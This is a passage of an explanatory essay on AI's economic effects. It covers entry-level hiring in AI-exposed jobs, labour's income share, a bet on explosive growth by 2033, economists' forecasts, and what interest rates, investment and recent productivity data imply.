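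The 1940s support his view that politics can change the distribution of income within a few years. It is harder to tell how much of the change since 1980 was due to power. In their simulation, Moll and colleagues attribute the whole fall in labour's share to automation, while Turchin attributes most of the lag in wages to workers' loss of power. They can't both be entirely right, and the two causes may reinforce each other, since a firm that can easily automate a job has less to fear from a strike. Unions are much weaker now than in the 1940s, so a similar reversal would need a different source of pressure.

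### Is AI keeping young people out of work?

The most closely watched evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for millions of American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compare occupations highly exposed to AI, meaning it can do many of their tasks, with less exposed ones. They find no widespread job losses in data up to June 2026. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

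The 19% is the gap between the two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If each group started with 100 jobs and the less exposed group grew to 110, the exposed group would have 89. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the study, explains that the gap was 15% in July 2025 and grew mostly because firms hired fewer people, not because they dismissed more. It adds that beginners used to learn to judge good work by doing the routine searches and first drafts that AI now does. As a result, firms may save money now but run short of experienced staff later.

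Pay has changed much less than employment. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that firms adjusted mainly by changing how many people they employed. The decline in employment was concentrated in jobs where AI does the work instead of helping people do it. Average wages can fail to show the problem because they leave out anyone who was never hired.

Other data partly support this. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis that also found falling employment among young workers in highly exposed occupations. *AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that the number of 22- to 25-year-olds entering the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 14% since 2022.

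In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey for June to August 2026 and found that recent graduates' unemployment had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Unemployment figures exclude people who want a job but aren't looking for one. Including them raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but that broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

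These findings are compatible. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café is missing from the payroll count of young programmers but isn't unemployed. The household survey also covers far fewer people than ADP's payroll records, so it could miss a modest effect. The payroll study is better for identifying which careers are becoming harder to enter, while the survey is better for measuring unemployment among graduates as a group.

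It is less certain how much of the gap AI caused. Some of the difference between exposed and less exposed jobs began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. When the researchers allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the result depends more on how they set up the calculation.

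Some critics blame the sharp rise in interest rates instead, since expensive borrowing discourages firms from hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that higher rates affect employment as a whole but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell most in exposed occupations. Interest rates are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though AI may not explain all of it either. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but likely by less than the headline 19%.

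Even a real gap between young and experienced workers isn't yet stratification, because the young will eventually replace the old. It could become stratification if fewer entry-level jobs made family background matter more, for instance because only parents with money or connections could support a child through years of unpaid training. None of these studies follows people long enough to test that.

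### Has AI changed who gets the income?

Labour's share of American income is very low, but most of the fall came before AI could have caused it. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for businesses outside farming, the share fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in 2016. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By the third quarter of 2025 the share was 53.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share fell by about four percentage points a decade from 2000 to 2016 and by slightly over three from 2016 to 2025, so the decline had not sped up. A single quarter's figure can be misleading, and AI could have contributed to the recent fall while some other cause faded, but these data give no reason to think so.

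AI may affect wealth sooner than wages, because share prices rise as soon as investors expect future profits. Share ownership was unequal long before AI. If American households' shares in AI companies gained $1 trillion and were distributed as unequally as their other publicly traded shares, the average household in the top 1% would gain about $400,000, and the average household in the poorest half about $150.

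Ownership of AI developers is even more concentrated, though not all the owners are families. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27%, employees and other investors held 47%, and a non-profit foundation held 26%. Microsoft's stake belongs indirectly to its many shareholders, including pension funds. The foundation has no heirs, so whether its stake widens the gap between families depends on how it spends the money.

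## What do economists, forecasters and investors expect now?

Most economists expect AI to raise American growth only slightly in the coming decades, even if AI becomes extremely capable by 2030. A few people have bet on an economic singularity, meaning explosive growth, by 2033. Investors' expectations are harder to infer, because real interest rates have risen and technology companies are spending enormous sums on AI, but both could happen without explosive growth. The latest figures for output and productivity are good, but well within the normal range.

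### A $300,000 bet

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed in August, is a wager on whether US real GDP per person will rise at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have staked $60,000 that it will. The economist Benjamin Moll, whose models of inequality were discussed earlier, and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 that it will not. The threshold is half the usual 30% for explosive growth, but about seven times America's long-run average.

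For each dollar at risk, MacAskill's side stands to gain four. If p is the probability of a 15% year, the bet breaks even when

4p = 1 − p

which gives p = 20%. MacAskill's side should therefore think the chance is above 20%, and Moll's side should think it is below. Nobody has to believe in 20% itself.

That calculation treats a dollar as equally valuable in both futures. If explosive growth made everyone so rich that an extra dollar mattered half as much, the equation would become 2p = 1 − p, and the break-even probability would be one third. Moll could then sensibly take the bet even if he thought the chance was 25%. The terms adjust the stakes for inflation, but not for how much an extra dollar matters to people who are richer. MacAskill's winnings, however, would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might need the money more if growth were explosive.

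The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 80 in a slump and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown 25% in a year, but people would be no richer than before the slump. Output per person would have to reach 115 to meet the bet's terms. The terms also specify that only humans count as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

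MacAskill's side accepted the same odds as Matthew Barnett did in a 2023 bet, but with an earlier deadline and a lower threshold. Barnett wins if world output or energy use exceeds its previous peak by 30% in any year before 2043, according to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. The stakes in Barnett's bet are shares in an index fund, which would probably gain value in a boom. Alex Tabarrok, who reported the newer bet in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, said he would side with Moll.

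### What do economists expect if AI succeeds?

Surveys cover far more people than a bet does, but they often ask vague questions. The Kent Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked whether AI would bring "a substantial increase" in the growth of income per person over ten years. Two economists who both expect an extra half a percentage point of growth a year could give opposite answers.

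For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Each person forecast average yearly US growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, first given everything they believed and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

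In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It outdoes every freelance programmer and paralegal, writes books good enough to win prizes, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. AI must be able to do these things as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone has adopted it. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%.

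The table gives the median long-term forecasts. Labour participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Growth averaged 2.4% in the five years to 2025.

| Group | Growth, 2045–2049 | If AI progress is rapid | Labour participation, 2050 | If AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55% |
| AI experts | 3% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% |
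| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60% | 57.7% |

Even the economists' 2.5% is higher than most official forecasts, which are close to 2%. The fall in participation is partly due to an ageing population. Karger and colleagues compare the slow and rapid scenarios and attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs by 2050 to AI.

The richest tenth of American households owned 71% of the country's household wealth in 2023. In the survey's rapid scenario, the median economist expected that share to reach 80% by 2050, a level last reached in 1939 according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. This would be a large rise in inequality, but the forecast doesn't cover whether the same families would stay in the richest tenth.

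The economists would probably side with Moll too. One year of 15% growth would bring a five-year average to nearly 5%, even if growth in the other four years were 2.5%. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual forecasts, they got less than a 10% chance of average growth above 4.6% in 2025–2029. But the bet runs for four more years, which the survey didn't cover.

Their forecast for the rapid scenario is hard to accept. If machines could do most work as cheaply as people by 2030, growth of only 3.5% some fifteen to twenty years later would mean that people had left most of this ability unused, or that shortages of a few inputs were limiting everything else. The economists most often pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and ageing populations. These are good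 reasons to expect a delay, but they don't clearly explain why it would last so long. The economists were also uncertain, with a median 80% range for growth in this scenario of 1% to 7%.

The sample has weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. The survey also closed before most of 2026's advances in AI. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and the best systems are already near or past that level.

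But updating the odds of each scenario might not change the growth forecasts much. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. AI progress could therefore exceed expectations for years without resolving the disagreement about growth.

### Why do forecasts differ so widely?

Published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. Anton Shenk compares them in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The table converts several of these estimates into the size of the economy after ten years, compared with what it would be at 2% growth, assuming that faster productivity growth raises output growth by the same amount.

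| Forecast | Effect of AI | Economy after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daron Acemoglu | 0.7% more productivity in total | 0.7% larger |
| OECD | about 0.5 points a year | 5% larger |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year | 16% larger |
| Anton Korinek's fastest scenario | total growth of 18% a year | 4 times as large |
| Highest in Shenk's range | 30 points a year | 13 times as large |

Acemoglu's and Korinek's figures differ about 250-fold when both are expressed per year. Shenk puts the difference at 25-fold because he compares a ten-year total with an annual rate. People disagree less than the range suggests, though, because some of the high numbers are for a scenario in which AI can do nearly all work, while Acemoglu's is a forecast.

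Shenk traces the spread to three assumptions. The first is about which tasks AI can learn. Acemoglu thinks AI easily learns tasks where success is clear, such as transcribing a recording, but not tasks where success depends on context, such as finding the cause of a patient's cough. He estimates that AI will affect only about 5% of output. Korinek thinks tasks lie on a continuous scale of difficulty and that AI will keep learning harder ones. Shenk suggests watching wages. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay holds up, Acemoglu is probably right.

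The second assumption is about how quickly organisations can adopt AI. A program may read medical scans better than most radiologists, but a hospital still needs regulators to approve it, insurers to pay for it, and a rule about who is liable when it misses a tumour. The OECD expects such obstacles to slow adoption, while Goldman Sachs expects organisations to overcome them in pursuit of profit. The spread of AI in health care would be a good test of these forecasts, since the obstacles there are unusually large.

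The last question is whether AI can automate innovation, so that growth keeps accelerating instead of returning to its usual rate after a one-time gain. Shenk would look for research output that rises with computing power rather than with the number of researchers.

In May 2026 he judged that the sceptics were ahead on all three. The AI proofs of that autumn are evidence against the sceptics on the third, at least in mathematics. But mathematicians can check a proof without running the kind of experiments a drug company needs to test a medicine.

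### What do interest rates show?

If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then charge more. In the standard model, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

r = ρ + θg

where g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and ρ (savers' impatience) and θ (their dislike of uneven consumption) are as in Moll's model of wealth. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

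Inflation-protected government bonds show the real rate directly, because their payments rise with prices. Vizer's *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (2026) reports that ten-year inflation-protected American bonds yielded 2.90% on 4 December 2026. Ordinary ten-year bonds yielded 5.01%, up 0.9 percentage points in a year, entirely because the real rate rose. In July, the Treasury sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a yield of 2.438%, the highest at such an auction since 2008, according to Eastmoney's *美国10年期TIPS中标收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026).

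A yield of 2.9% means that investors as a group don't expect explosive growth in the next decade, though they could still give it a modest chance. Suppose there is a 20% chance that growth in the second half of the decade averages 30% a year instead of 2%. If that boom happened, people would be about 3.4 times as rich when a ten-year bond matured as they would be without it. If θ is 1, each dollar from the bond would then be worth only about 30% as much to them. Averaged over both possibilities, the final payment is worth 14% less, so buyers would want a yield about 1.5 points higher.

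By the same method, the past year's rise of 0.9 points would correspond to an increase of about 12 percentage points in the chance of such a boom, for example from 8% to 20%. But this assumes that expectations of AI growth caused the entire rise, which is unlikely because government borrowing and central bank policy also affect real rates. Data centre construction affects them too, because companies borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars push up rates even if the projects later fail.

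The 30-year inflation-protected bond, which matures in 2056, yielded 2.7% in May 2026. If buyers had seen an even chance that a boom would make its final payment almost worthless to them, they would have wanted about 2.3 points of yield to compensate for that risk, leaving only 0.4 points for everything else. Yields have sometimes been that low, but it seems more likely that most buyers thought a boom before 2056 had less than an even chance, or hadn't considered it.

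### What does AI investment imply?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and were forecast to invest about $755 billion in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even.

They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, the companies must have owned about $620 billion worth. Now suppose that AI's productivity rises by a factor of m, so that the companies want m times as much equipment. Over four years, they have to replace a quarter of the old stock, expand it to the new size, and replace a quarter of the larger stock three times. The total cost in billions of dollars is

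620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m)

Wachter and Wachter put actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, which makes m about 2.7. Because AI is still a small part of the economy, a jump of this size would raise GDP by only about 5% by 2030.

They then add a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and the same again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
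| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

They use "singularity" to mean two further jumps, and nothing in that scenario becomes infinite. Its extra output adds about 7% a year when spread over seven years, but the growth would be concentrated near the end and could produce a year fast enough for MacAskill's side to win.

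Investment data support only the first jump. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances to represent maximum uncertainty, so the 25% probability of their singularity scenario is assumed rather than inferred from what investors do. That scenario accounts for more than half of the average extra GDP across the three scenarios.

Even the first jump is only what company managers seem to expect, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that they may be wrong, as managers were when telecommunications companies laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each company may also be spending as if it will win most of the market, which they can't all do. But cautious managers might be investing too little. Still, today's spending is far below the $25 trillion that the GATE model of rapid automation implied for 2025, so managers seem to be betting on a very valuable technology, but not on imminent explosive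 growth.

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use share prices. American companies in the S&P 500 paid dividends of about 1% of their share price in May 2026. If shareholders require a real return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. This probably overstates how fast total payouts will grow, because many companies also return money by buying back shares, which raises the dividend on each remaining share.

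In the same model, the possibility of future AI booms raises the rate on a perfectly safe bond by only about half a percentage point, but it raises the extra return investors demand for holding shares by about three points. A small change in bond yields is therefore compatible with a large but very uncertain effect of AI on growth, which is another reason not to rely on interest rates alone.

### What do the latest figures rule out?

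The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose by about 1.1% in those three months and would rise by 4.3% if it kept up that pace for a year, which it rarely does. The rate was 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. It was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP* (2026) reports an early estimate of 2.9% for the last quarter of 2026.

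Investment was one of the main sources of the latest growth. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it, although imported chips don't count as American output. So GDP can rise because companies expect AI to be productive, before it has made anyone else more productive.

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better measure of AI's effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, shows these growth rates for businesses outside farming:

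| Period | Yearly productivity growth |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2026, as an annual rate | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

The 4.9% is the highest quarterly rate since 2020, but the bureau first estimated 3.6% and may revise the figure again. Over a full year, growth is close to the average since 1947. It is faster than in the 2010s, but that improvement is measured from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year, which shows no sign of robots taking over factory work.

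Two figures in the same release are more unusual. Productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose 5% in a year, and labour's share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947, from the 53.8% reported a year earlier. That decline was several times the average annual decline since 2000. Both changes would fit with AI raising profits faster than wages, but one year is too short to distinguish this from ordinary fluctuations, and the figures may be revised.

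These figures show that explosive growth has not yet begun. They are of little use for testing the smallest forecasts, because Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year is far smaller than a routine revision to a single quarter's growth figure. They also don't rule out a year of 15% growth by 2033. If growth in GDP per person were 2% in 2026 and doubled every two years, it would reach 4% in 2028, 8% in 2030 and 16% in 2032. Moll's side could therefore still lose, even though today's figures would be normal in an ordinary decade.
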